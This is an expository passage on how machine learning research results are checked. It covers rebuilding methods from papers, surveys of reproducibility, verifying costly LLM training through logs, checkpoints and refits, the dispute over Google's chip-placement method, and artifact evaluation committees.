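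Sensitive data can stay available through controlled access, where people apply and accept conditions, as Duke's ethics board had originally required. The checker depends on whoever grants access, and that person may refuse or leave the institution. If the owner cannot share the data, they can run the checker's code on it and return only the scores, as competition organisers do with hidden test data. But the checker has to trust that the owner ran the code on the right data.

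If a paper used a commercial model that has since changed or disappeared, a checker can repeat the experiment with an open model, whose weights anyone can save and verify with a checksum. The checker's report has to declare the substitution, because the experiment is now a replication in a new setting, and a failure would not show that the original result was wrong. An open model cannot be used to check a claim about the commercial model itself, such as its score on a test of medical knowledge.

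## Rebuilding a method from the paper alone

Without released code, the checker has to rebuild the method from the paper, and some checkers do so even when the code is public. Rebuilding usually takes longer than re-execution, and a failure is harder to interpret, because the checker has to make many choices that the paper doesn't specify.

### From the text to a working program

Suppose only the paper on the digit classifier was published. The checker first turns it into a specification that lists the inputs, each operation in order, the quantity that training minimises and the method used to measure accuracy. If an equation and the pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-plain language) disagree, the checker records both versions.

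The next step is to list everything the program needs that the paper doesn't settle. An invented list might look like this:

| Decision | What the paper gives | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | "We normalise the images" | Rescale 0–255 to 0–1, or subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation |
| Starting weights | Nothing | Random numbers with variance 1/n or 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to a unit |
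| Learning rate (the size of each correction) | "0.1" | Constant, or falling gradually to zero |
| Final model | "20 passes over the training images" | The weights after the last pass, or those that did best on held-out images |

These choices can change the training substantially. A learning rate that falls from 0.1 to zero along a cosine curve, a common schedule, averages 0.05, half the constant rate. Starting weights matter more in deeper networks. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. If the starting weights in such a network have a variance of 1/n, the mean square of the signal roughly halves at each layer, so after ten layers typical values are about 1/32 their original size and training can stall. With a variance of 2/n, the signal keeps its size. A digit classifier with three layers would probably recover from the wrong choice, but a much deeper network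 might not.

If a paper describes four decisions that can each be read two ways, there are 16 possible programs, or 48 runs with three seeds. That is feasible if a run takes minutes, but not if it takes several days. Papers often leave out the computing time as well. Salunkhe and colleagues could take it directly from the paper for only 20 of their 100 targets.

Cited papers can fill many of the gaps, because authors often leave out what they took from earlier work. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of PGL, a recommendation method that links each item to similar items. Two earlier methods, FREEDOM and LATTICE, offer code for this step. FREEDOM computes the links in a fixed way, while LATTICE combines image and text similarities using weights learned during training. Either version would run inside a rebuilt PGL without an error, but the official code uses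 the fixed kind.

The checker then tests the parts before running the whole. If the digit classifier has 784 inputs (one per pixel), layers of 300 and 100 units and ten outputs, it has 266,610 adjustable numbers. A rebuilt version with 266,200 lacks the constant that each unit adds to its sum. Before training, a classifier that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, so a starting loss of 9 points to an error. The checker can also rebuild the older method first. If that method doesn't reach its published 98.2%, the fault may lie in the data or the evaluation, which both methods share. In tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, AI agents most often went wrong by writing the method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers, which happened in 63 of 400 runs.

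The checker should compare results with the paper's reported result last, and should not use that comparison to choose between readings of the paper, because a wrong program can match by chance. If 16 wrong programs each had an independent 10% chance of landing within the tolerance, the chance that at least one would match would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If several readings remain after the earlier steps, the checker should run all of them and report every result.

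### How much an unstated choice can matter

Some of the best measurements come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots with several popular methods and changed one setting at a time. One method, TRPO, limits how much the robot's behaviour can change at each training step. Its policy network chooses the robot's movements, and its value network estimates future reward.

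The table gives TRPO's scores on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Each is an average over five runs, with its standard error. By default, each network has two layers of 64 units that use the tanh function.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original TRPO code, default settings | 1,939 ± 140 |
| Policy network with layers of 400 and 300 units | 1,791 ± 224 |
| Policy network with layers of 100, 50 and 25 units | 2,151 ± 27 |
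| ReLU instead of tanh in the policy network | 3,041 ± 161 |
| ReLU instead of tanh in the value network | 2,281 ± 91 |
| rllab's code, default settings | 834 ± 317 |
| OpenAI's code, default settings | 205 ± 256 |

The smaller differences may be due to chance, since two groups of five TRPO runs that differed only in their seeds also had clearly different averages. But the original code scored more than nine times as high as OpenAI's with the same settings. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, OpenAI's version scored highest of the three at 2,828 and rllab's scored lowest at 1,303, so the gap doesn't show that one program is better overall. The programs differed in details that papers often omit, such as the algorithm that trains the value network.

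These choices also affect one another. PPO, a related method, scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah with the small policy network and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units. On average, each update changed the larger network's policy 33.5 times as much, by a standard measure. Henderson and colleagues suggest that such a network may need a different learning rate or a different limit on each update. A checker who guesses the wrong network size could therefore conclude that a correct learning rate doesn't work.

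Preprocessing has similar effects. Researchers who use another method, DDPG, often multiply all rewards by a constant such as 0.1 before training. In one of Henderson and colleagues' experiments, DDPG failed to learn when the constant was below 0.01. Programs with similar scores may also behave differently. In one task, a simulated swimmer can score about 130 by curling up and flailing, so a checker should also watch a recording of what the program learned.

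Henderson and colleagues did not establish which details caused the gaps between programs. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) took up that question and described various hand-made techniques that differ between codebases. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compared five popular PPO programs in 56 test environments. Three of them beat human performance in half of their trials, and the other two did so in fewer than 15%. Even the three better programs differed significantly in nine environments. If experienced developers' versions of a famous method disagree this much, a first attempt to rebuild a new method from its paper can easily miss the published score.

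### Unwritten knowledge

Li, Wang and colleagues sort the missing details into three kinds of "tacit knowledge", a term they take from the sociologist Harry Collins. Their definitions depend on what someone would need, beyond the paper, to make the right decision:

- **Relational:** the cited papers and their code are enough.
- **Somatic:** someone has to run the program and learn from its errors and results.
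- **Collective:** the answer is a habit of the field, visible only across many other papers' code.

Collins defines somatic and relational knowledge more strictly than Li, Wang and colleagues do. *The Relic Condition* (2026) summarises his somatic knowledge as held in the body and impossible to put fully into words, and his relational knowledge as something that could be written down but that nobody has seen a reason to write. Li, Wang and colleagues count training schedules and the order of a table's dimensions as somatic, but an author could state either in a sentence. By Collins's definitions, most of what a checker misses is relational, so authors could have supplied it.

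The definitions by Li, Wang and colleagues also exclude any decision that can't be determined from public sources, such as a learning rate that the authors picked by hand and never reported. The checker has to ask the authors about these or try several values.

Li, Wang and colleagues built a system, PaperRepro, with a component for each kind of knowledge. It borrows code from cited papers, runs and repairs its own program, and uses lessons collected from rebuilding 191 other papers. They tested it on 40 recent papers about recommendation, time series and graphs. PaperRepro's results differed from those of the official code by 10.0% on average, compared with 34.7% for the best competing system. In recommendation and time series, it copied or adapted more than 70% of the code in its first drafts from cited work, although this doesn't prove that the original authors started from the same code.

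Li, Wang and colleagues then removed one component at a time:

| Version | Gap in recommendation | Gap in time series |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without analysis of cited code | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without lessons from other papers | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without running and repairing | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Running the program appears to matter most, but a crash counts as a 100% gap, so much of the increase in the last row may come from ordinary crashes rather than from subtle knowledge about training.

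A bigger problem with using PaperRepro to check papers is that it keeps revising its code until the result is close enough to the official one or it runs out of attempts. This is useful for someone who wants a working copy of a method they already trust. But because the official result influences which version of the code is kept, a match is weak evidence that the paper's description leads to the published number.

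Missing details also make results harder to reproduce outside machine learning. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, had AI agents reproduce social science results from the papers' descriptions of their methods. They traced most errors to incomplete descriptions and a smaller share to agents that misunderstood or ignored the text.

### Raff's 255 papers

Between 2012 and 2017, Edward Raff tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers, published from 1984 to 2017, without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 162 of them, or 63.5%, as he reports in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019). Many of the methods were for JSAT, his own machine learning library.

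He counted an attempt as a success if his program confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims. If the paper claimed a 700-fold speed-up, a 300-fold one was enough because it is the same order of magnitude. For comparisons between methods, at least 90% of the new method's rankings had to agree with the paper. He accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones only as a last resort. These rules suit varied papers well, but they are looser than a tolerance for a single target result.

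Raff recorded 26 features of each paper, of which ten had a statistically significant link with success. The table shows six of them.

| Feature | Papers rebuilt |
|---|---|
| Readings needed to write the full program | One: 45 of 45; two or three: 70 of 78; four or five: 33 of 57; six or more: 14 of 75 |
| Settings such as the learning rate | Given: 138 of 192; partly given: 3 of 8; missing: 21 of 55 |
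| Pseudocode | Close to real code: 14 of 17; mostly complete: 67 of 102; terse steps: 23 of 57; none: 58 of 79 |
| Style | Mainly experiments: 66 of 80; balanced: 65 of 91; mainly theory: 31 of 84 |
| Length of the program | Up to 500 lines: 82 of 103; up to 1,500: 50 of 88; longer: 30 of 64 |
| Hardware needed | Desktop: 135 of 213; consumer GPU: 24 of 29; server: 3 of 3; cluster: 0 of 10 |

The most surprising result is that papers without pseudocode were rebuilt more often than papers whose pseudocode gave only terse steps, perhaps because the text explained the method properly, while terse steps made readers switch between the pseudocode and the text. Papers with released code were rebuilt slightly more often (92 of 136, against 70 of 119), but the difference was not significant. The year of publication made no significant difference either.

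The link with readability is partly built into its definition, because Raff counted how often he had to read a paper before he felt he had the whole method in code, and he would naturally reread a paper he couldn't get to work. The findings on the number of tables and the number of equations per page are weaker. With 26 tests at the 5% level, about one would come out significant by chance. Correcting for the number of tests would lower the limit to about 0.002, which these two would not pass (their p-values are 0.010 and 0.004) but the other eight would.

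The largest difference was between papers whose authors answered questions and papers whose authors didn't. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers and rebuilt 22 of the 26 that got a reply, but only one of the 24 that didn't. He probably wrote mostly about papers giving him trouble, since he rebuilt 46% of these 50 and 68% of the other 205. The replies may have supplied missing details or, as Raff notes, motivated him to keep trying. Authors who answer questions may also write more careful papers.

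Raff did not record why each attempt failed, but from memory he lists unclear notation, missing steps, missing settings, and formulas whose derivatives the reader had to work out. He rarely suspected that a result was false.

All of this rests on one person's attempts at papers he chose himself. He rebuilt 27 of 28 deep learning papers but none of the six Bayesian ones, which may reflect his background more than a difference between the two fields. Some methods were so well known that lecture notes could help him, which would raise the success rate. He also dropped any paper if he saw the authors' code before he had succeeded. This probably raised the rate too, because a paper he could not rebuild without looking at the code would not count as a failure.

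Raff's 63.5% success rate is also much higher than the 33% that Gundersen and colleagues reported for papers with data but no code. However, they spent at most 40 working hours on each paper, whereas Raff's longest successful effort spanned four and a half years.

### How long a rebuild takes

Raff later argued against classing papers as simply reproducible or irreproducible, since an attempt that fails after a month might succeed after a year. In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), he used the start dates in his reading software and the history of JSAT on GitHub to time 90 of the 162 successful reproductions. The median was 53.5 days, but a few papers took years, which raised the mean to 218.8. These are calendar days, so they include time he spent on other work.

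Medical researchers use survival analysis to study how long patients live, including patients who are still alive when the study ends. Raff used it to study how long it takes to rebuild a paper's method, with a successful rebuild in place of a death. He treated each failed paper as one he might still rebuild later. He did not know how long he had spent on the failures, so he assigned each of them 218.8 days. Using the median instead gave similar conclusions.

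Raff's model has the form λ(t|x) = exp(x·β) λ₀(t), where λ is the rate at which papers not yet rebuilt get rebuilt at time t, λ₀ is a baseline rate, x lists the paper's features and β gives each feature's weight. The value of exp(β) was 4.46 for the most readable papers and 0.27 for the least readable, so the most readable papers were rebuilt at about 16 times the rate of the least readable. Raff interprets the 4.46 as dividing the time by that factor, but this holds only if the baseline rate stays constant.

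A more flexible model suggested that longer papers took less time to rebuild, up to about 35 pages, and that papers with more than about one graph per page took slightly longer. Rebuilding times also appeared to have grown since 2005, although the simpler model showed no effect of publication year. Raff calls the results initial evidence and estimates that 125 people working under the same conditions would need about a thousand person-years to collect a better dataset.

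### Gains that depend on a weak baseline

A faithful rebuild can confirm every number in a paper and still give a wrong impression of progress. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural network methods for recommending items, published at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They used the original code where possible, so this was mostly re-execution. When code or data were missing, they wrote to all the authors and waited 30 days. They could reproduce seven of the 18 methods.

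"Are We Really Making Much Progress?" compared seven neural recommendation methods with simple baselines, such as recommending what similar users liked, and searched through 35 settings for each baseline on each dataset. Six of the neural methods did not consistently beat these baselines. The seventh did, but it didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

One of the six was CMN. The CMN paper reported that the method outperformed every baseline but did not explain how those baselines were tuned. The table gives the share of users whose one held-out test item was among the top five recommendations.

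| Method | CiteULike-a | Pinterest | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | 80.7% | 68.7% | 42.0% |
| Similar users | 82.1% | 68.9% | 35.1% |
| Simple graph method (RP³β) | 82.3% | 70.2% | 35.1% |
| Most popular items for everyone | 18.0% | 16.7% | 54.3% |

On Epinions, showing everyone the same popular items beat all the personalised methods. On Pinterest, the gap between CMN and the similar-users method is small enough to be chance, but the CMN paper had claimed a clear lead. Only the simple methods got a new search for good settings. The comparison is still reasonably fair, because Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues ran the neural methods with the settings that the original papers had reported as best for the same data, code and evaluation.

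A longer follow-up by Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, also found that simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 neural methods the team could reproduce. Raff acknowledges that he could not detect this kind of problem from his data, because he tested only whether he could obtain what each paper reported. A checker who wants to test a claimed improvement should therefore spend as much effort tuning the baseline as the authors spent on the new method.

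### When a failed rebuild counts against the paper

Re-execution and rebuilding catch different problems:

| Problem | Re-execution | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| The text omits a necessary detail | Misses it | Usually shows a mismatch |
| A bug in the authors' code raises the score | Repeats the bug and the score | Usually shows a mismatch |
| The authors copied a number wrongly into the paper | Usually shows it | Hard to distinguish from normal variation |
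| The public dataset has test images in its training set | Misses it | Misses it if the checker uses the same files |
| The baseline is badly tuned | Misses it | Misses it unless the checker tunes the baseline |

Raff argues that a sound and complete paper should allow others to rebuild its method without the code. On that view, a failed rebuild caused by a missing setting counts against the paper's description of its method, even if its claim is true. It takes more evidence to count a failed rebuild against the claim itself.

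How much more depends on how often the checker would succeed with a correct paper. In an invented case, 90% of similar papers are correct. The checker can rebuild 60% of the correct ones, and gets a match by luck for 10% of the wrong ones. After a failure, the probability that the paper is correct is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 80%.

If the authors have answered all questions and the checker would now succeed with 90% of correct papers, the same calculation gives 50%. A failure after a helpful exchange is therefore much stronger evidence against the paper than a failure from the text alone. The evidence is stronger still if the checker's intermediate numbers match the paper's, the baseline was rebuilt correctly, or a second person fails independently.

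A good time to write to the authors is after searching the cited work but before running an expensive target experiment. The paper may already answer earlier questions, while waiting longer may waste weeks on a wrong guess. Specific questions, such as whether the learning rate stayed constant, are easier to answer than a report that the method doesn't work. If the authors' code exists, the checker can leave it unread until finishing a first complete attempt, then compare the two programs to find the cause of any mismatch.

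The checker should record the result obtained from the text alone before opening the code or using the authors' answers, and report it separately from any later result. If the checker gets the published number only after the authors explain an omitted step, the claim has passed the test, and the authors should add the step to the paper.

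## Checking results that are too expensive to repeat

Large language models are so expensive to train that almost nobody can check them by training them again. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document one such run in unusual detail. Their team at the Allen Institute for AI had 1,024 H100 GPUs and took about 56 days to train and evaluate a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. That comes to

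56 × 24 × 1,024 ≈ 1.38 million GPU-hours,

or about $2.75 million at $2 per hour. This counts the whole cluster, although the first 9.5 days of training used only half of it. It leaves out the research that led to the final recipe.

Other projects use far less compute. *OpenMHC* (2026), which develops models for data from wearable devices, used up to 3,600 GPU-hours on academic clusters, including about 2,200 for exploratory work. *LinMix* (2026), on choosing the mix of text for training language models, used about 51,000. An artifact committee volunteer with an eight-H100 machine for two weeks could use about 2,700 GPU-hours. In contrast, *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 6 million GPU-hours for the Swiss model Apertus-70B.

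| Budget | GPU-hours | Compared with the Olmo run |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 6,000,000 | 436% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 1,376,000 | 100% |
| *LinMix*, whole project | 51,000 | 3.7% |
| *OpenMHC*, whole project | 3,600 | 0.3% |
| Eight GPUs for two weeks | 2,700 | 0.2% |

The GPUs differ, so the percentages are rough. The volunteer's machine would need almost 20 years for the Olmo run. A checker can instead test part of the result, and the options differ in what they can miss:

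| Check | What a success supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate released weights | This model gets this score | How the authors trained it |
| Read the training logs | The run looks normal | Invented logs, discarded runs |
| Re-run segments of training | The recorded data and settings lead from one saved model to the next | Test questions in the training data |
| Refit published measurements | The conclusion follows from the measurements | Errors in the measurements |
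| Run a small version | The method works at that size | Effects that depend on scale |
| Rebuild the whole model openly | A published recipe works | Errors in another team's figures |

### Released weights and logs

The Olmo team released the training data and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) along with the final weights. A checker can therefore confirm the final model's 80.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics questions, evaluate the checkpoints to see which stage of training raised the score, and search the training data for the test questions.

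Training logs record values such as the loss and speed at each step, and it is easy to check whether these are plausible. The Olmo team's main pretraining phase processed 5.5 trillion tokens in about 977,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 1,600 tokens per second on each GPU. A log showing the same model running ten times faster on the same hardware would need an explanation. Logs counted as evidence in the AI-assisted check at the MLSys 2026 conference.

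However, logs are much better at revealing mistakes than fraud. For *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) simulated a researcher who stops training early and fills in the rest of the log with earlier values plus a little noise. Three statistical detectors rated a randomly chosen fake log as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

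### Re-running segments of the training

If the authors saved checkpoints, a checker can load one, repeat the next few training steps and compare the result with the following checkpoint. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) turned this into a formal procedure in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted to help owners prove that they had trained a model, and to let people who outsource training check the work. The procedure has three steps:

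1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, together with a list of the examples in each batch, hashes of the data and the training settings.
2. The checker picks some intervals, starts from the saved weights and repeats the recorded steps.
3. The checker measures the distance between the new weights and the saved ones, and accepts the interval if the distance is below a threshold.

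The threshold has to be larger than the differences that rounding causes, but much smaller than the distance between two separate training runs. The segments also have to be short, because rounding differences grow with every step.

The number of segments to re-run depends on how much of the run might be false. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals, ten of them are false, and the checker draws k at random without repeats. The chance of missing all ten is

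(1000 − k)/1000 × (999 − k)/999 × … × (991 − k)/991.

If 10 of 1,000 intervals are false, a checker must draw 258 at random to have no more than a 5% chance of missing all the false ones. The simpler formula 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of intervals drawn, gives 299 because it ignores that the checker never draws the same interval twice. If 100 intervals were false, 29 draws would be enough, but if only one was, the checker would need 950.

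Re-running 258 of 1,000 intervals from the main pretraining phase of Olmo 3 would take about 252,000 GPU-hours, or $500,000. Shorter intervals would make the check much cheaper. If the developer saved 10,000 checkpoints, the same false stretches would cover 100 intervals, and the checker would need to re-run 294 of the 10,000, which would take about 29,000 GPU-hours, or $57,000. However, the extra checkpoints need more storage. In 32-bit numbers, a checkpoint of a model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 384 GB if it includes the two running averages that the Adam training method keeps for each weight, so 10,000 checkpoints would fill 3.8 million GB.

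Nguyen and colleagues reduce storage by having the developer publish a hash of each epoch's checkpoints (an epoch is one pass through the data). The checker then draws segments at random, and the developer deletes the others. The hash stops the developer from changing a checkpoint after learning which segments the checker picked. But if the checker draws a fixed total number of segments, one epoch at a time, a developer who has seen the last draw can safely fake the remaining training.

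In tests on small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, the checker re-ran ten segments of 50 steps for each. The check caught every run with tampered training steps or labels, because those changes affected every segment. When 10% of a run was invented, 31% to 49% of such runs passed, depending on the network. With 30% invented, 2% to 4% passed, and with half invented, none did. Re-running the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the full procedure required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining, mainly because the checker also trained a reference model to set the threshold. For a model like Olmo 3, the check is only useful if it avoids retraining, so a checker would have to set the threshold from a few honest segments instead.

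These tests did not include a determined forger. Fang, Jia and colleagues, who include some of the method's inventors, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that forgers could pass the original check using fewer computing resources than training takes. They concluded that a provably secure version would require a better theory of how deep learning works. Segment checks are therefore more useful for finding honest authors' errors than for ruling out fraud.

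Even an honest segment may fail the check on different hardware. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), training the same model on an H100 and on an older V100 can give similar accuracy but very different predictions. In an example from *Hawkeye* (2026), the same calculation returns 0 on an L40S GPU and 0.0020 on an A100. One proposed solution is to round intermediate results so that small differences disappear before they accumulate. *Hawkeye* instead aims to reproduce the GPU's own differences. A checker with eight GPUs also has to split up sums differently from an original cluster of hundreds, which changes the order of the additions. The simplest solution is to use the same type of GPU and a threshold measured on honest segments, but the threshold can become very loose. For one of the networks Nguyen and colleagues tested, it ranged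 from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved during the segment. One partly invented segment passed because the threshold was so loose.

A successful segment check does not show how many other runs the authors trained and discarded. The checker should confirm that the segments form one chain ending at the released model, because someone could otherwise supply genuine segments from a different run.

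### Refitting published measurements

Some expensive papers draw their main conclusion from a calculation that anyone can redo. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text to find the best balance between size and data for a given computing budget. Their result became known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after one of their models. It describes a model's loss with the formula

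L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five values come from fitting the formula to the measured losses.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), the research group Epoch checked this fit by recovering 240 data points, compared with more than 400 in the original, and fitting the formula again. For A it got 482, with a standard error of 125, against the published 406. The differences in A, B and α weren't statistically significant individually, but as a set the five values differed from the published ones by far more than chance would explain. This can happen because a change in one value can offset a change in another. If A and α both rise, the predicted losses may barely change, so the data can leave each one uncertain while ruling out most combinations of the two.

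Rounding the exponent β also matters, because changing it by 0.005 changes the last term by about 15% at a trillion tokens. Epoch found that a more precise value of β greatly changed how well the original formula fitted the data. Authors who publish a fitted formula should therefore give unrounded values, and preferably the measurements.

The refit did not overturn the practical advice. Hoffmann and colleagues had used three methods to find the best balance, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that two agreed and the third did not. That paper tested how the results respond to various changes and confirmed the original guidance. The refit could test only the analysis. If Hoffmann and colleagues had trained the models badly or recorded the wrong losses, fitting the same points again would have repeated the error.

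### Rebuilding large models in the open

A few groups have the money to train a large model and release everything. EleutherAI's Pythia models were an early example in 2023. The Allen Institute followed with *OLMo* (2024) and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The second paper covers models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, released with their code, data, checkpoints and logs. Ettinger and colleagues list Marin, Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2 as other fully open models.

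The first OLMo project included a rare repeat at full scale. The team trained its model on two clusters, one with AMD GPUs and the other with Nvidia GPUs. After 2 trillion tokens, the two versions performed almost identically on the team's evaluations, despite small differences in batch size. This is good evidence that the code and recipe do not depend on one brand of hardware. The same team did both runs, so this was not an independent reproduction.

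Open rebuilds also test whether methods described by other companies can work. Open-R1, which Hugging Face started in 2025, set out to rebuild the missing data and training code behind DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek had released as weights. Olmo 3 was not an attempt to copy a particular model, but it allows a similar comparison with Alibaba's Qwen 3, whose training data are not public:

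| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think, 32 billion | Qwen 3, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 67.3 |

Olmo reached mathematics scores similar to Qwen's with about a sixth of the training tokens, so high scores there do not require secret data. But this doesn't confirm how Alibaba trained Qwen. If a rebuild falls short, as Olmo does on science questions, the cause could be the data, the recipe or the smaller amount of training.

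### Small versions of large experiments

Training a smaller model is often the only way to test a new method on an ordinary budget. In *LinMix*, training a 30-million-parameter model took 0.2 GPU-hours, while training a 4-billion-parameter model took 1,700. The project trained about 7,000 small models, using 6,600 GPU-hours in total. It then used about 17,000 on ten runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, so it did not rely on the small ones alone. The organisers of the ICML 2026 reproduction challenge labelled scaled-down checks "toy".

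If an effect is missing in a small run, this says nothing about the large one in any of the following cases:

- **Both small models score at chance.** Ettinger and colleagues warn that small models can do no better than guessing on some tests. If two models each get 25% on questions with four options, the test can't show which training method is better.
- **The expected effect is smaller than the noise.** In the earlier example with a tolerance of 1.4 points, a real gain of half a point would usually go unnoticed.
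- **The small version leaves out something the method needs**, such as a large batch, a long training run or earlier training on other data.
- **The paper claims the effect only above a certain size**, and the small run is below it.

Failing to find an effect in a smaller run counts against the paper if the paper also reported the effect at that size and the run was precise enough to detect it. It helps to test for an effect already known to exist at that size too, because a run that misses the known effect can't be trusted to rule out the new one.

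### The dispute over Google's chip-placement method

The best-known dispute over a small-budget check concerns chip design. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could arrange the large blocks on a chip, such as memory, in under six hours, and that the layouts matched or beat those of human experts on all key measures. They released code in January 2022, but they kept most of the chip designs private and released two functions only as compiled programs that others couldn't read.

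Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's method on public designs. They compared its layouts with those from human experts, commercial software and simulated annealing, an old technique that makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer bad ones as it goes on. In their first study, annealing and human experts did better than Google's method.

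Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), three of the method's creators, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that this study had not tested their method. They had four main objections:

- **Pre-training.** The *Nature* team first trained the program on 20 other chip blocks for 48 hours. Cheng and colleagues started from scratch each time. In Google's own test on a public processor design called Ariane, training from scratch took 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained version achieved in six.
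- **Compute.** Cheng and colleagues used 26 processes to collect experience, compared with 512 in *Nature*, and eight GPUs instead of 16.
- **Convergence.** The published training curves for four designs showed that Cheng and colleagues had stopped too early.
- **Chip technology.** The test designs used older 45- and 12-nanometre technology, while the *Nature* designs were below 7.

For the third objection, Goldie and colleagues needed only the logs to see that two of the curves were still improving, so they did not have to repeat any training.

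Cheng and colleagues then repeated their work with more computation. The revised version, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, used 256 collection processes, trained for twice the suggested number of rounds and added 7-nanometre designs. It also tested the pre-trained model that Google had released in August 2024. They kept eight GPUs because an earlier Google paper had recommended that setup, and used the same batch size as the *Nature* paper.

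The table shows the results on Google's public version of Ariane and on a version four times as large. The cost combines wire length, density and congestion, and lower is better. The reinforcement learning runs used eight GPUs and 576 processor threads, and annealing used 80 threads.

| Method | Ariane, 133 large blocks | Four copies, 532 large blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Google's published reference run | 0.787 | not reported |
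| Google's method from scratch | 0.772 in 38 hours | did not converge |
| Google's pre-trained model | 0.761 in 55 hours | 0.707 in 189 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.750 in 11 hours | 0.693 in 10 hours |

On the small design, the checkers did slightly better than Google's reference run, so their computing budget probably doesn't explain the result there. Pre-training made little difference to that result. On the large design, however, training from scratch failed and the pre-trained model worked. Testing only the small design would have suggested that pre-training hardly mattered, a mistake Goldie and colleagues had warned about. Annealing still did better on both designs, with far less computing.

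The results on the finished layouts were less one-sided. Across nine combinations of design and technology, annealing produced shorter wires than the pre-trained model in seven. The pre-trained model had fewer timing problems in five according to the results table, or six according to the text. The cost that both programs minimise also predicts the finished chip's timing poorly. In 30 layouts of one design, its rank correlations with two timing measures were 0.05 and 0.09, where 1 means perfect agreement. Human experts beat the pre-trained model in five of the six comparisons on larger designs.

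Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues invented the method, and Kahng was the senior author of RePlAce, one of the older programs that Google claimed to beat. Goldie and colleagues point out that another Google team reproduced the *Nature* results, that *Nature* upheld the paper after an investigation, and that Google has used the layouts in several generations of its AI chips. Outsiders can't check the internal reproduction or compare those layouts with alternatives, because the designs are private. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful published reproduction by anyone outside Google.

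The revised study answers most of the objections about compute and convergence, and it shows that on these public designs, annealing is usually at least as good with much less computing. It does not show whether Google's method does better on Google's own chip blocks, or how well pre-training works with more varied designs. When Cheng and colleagues pre-trained their own models on variants of one large design, training converged with three or four variants but failed with five or seven, and they could not tell whether more computing would fix this. To settle both questions, Google would have to release some of the private designs, or let outsiders run a well-tuned annealing program on them and publish the scores.

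## Artifact evaluation committees and badges

An artifact evaluation committee checks a paper's artifacts in the weeks between acceptance and publication, while the authors can still answer questions and fix faults. In 2008, the database conference SIGMOD began checking whether others could repeat its authors' experiments. The software engineering conference ESEC/FSE set up the first formal committee in 2011. In the January 2026 talk *Artifact Evaluation*, Stoica dates the first committees in programming languages to 2013, in security to 2017 and in computer systems to 2019.

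The most detailed record comes from EuroSys, a computer systems conference. In *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys*, D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues (2025) describe the rounds they chaired from 2021 to 2025.

### From acceptance to badge

Conferences differ in the details, but most follow these steps:

1. **Recruitment.** The organisers invite volunteers to join the committee, mostly PhD students and early-career researchers. At EuroSys, each volunteer usually checks one to three artifacts, and each artifact gets about three reviews.
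2. **Submission.** Authors of accepted papers decide whether to take part and which badges to apply for. They upload the artifact with instructions and a list of the paper's main claims, matched to the experiments that support them.
3. **Short test.** Evaluators "kick the tires" by installing the software and running a small example. USENIX, which runs the networking conference NSDI, suggests instructions that take about 30 minutes to follow.
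4. **Repairs.** Evaluators report problems such as dead links and missing libraries, and the authors send a corrected version.
5. **Full check.** Evaluators run the experiments and compare the results with the claims.
6. **Decision.** The evaluators agree on the badges, which appear on the first page of the published paper.

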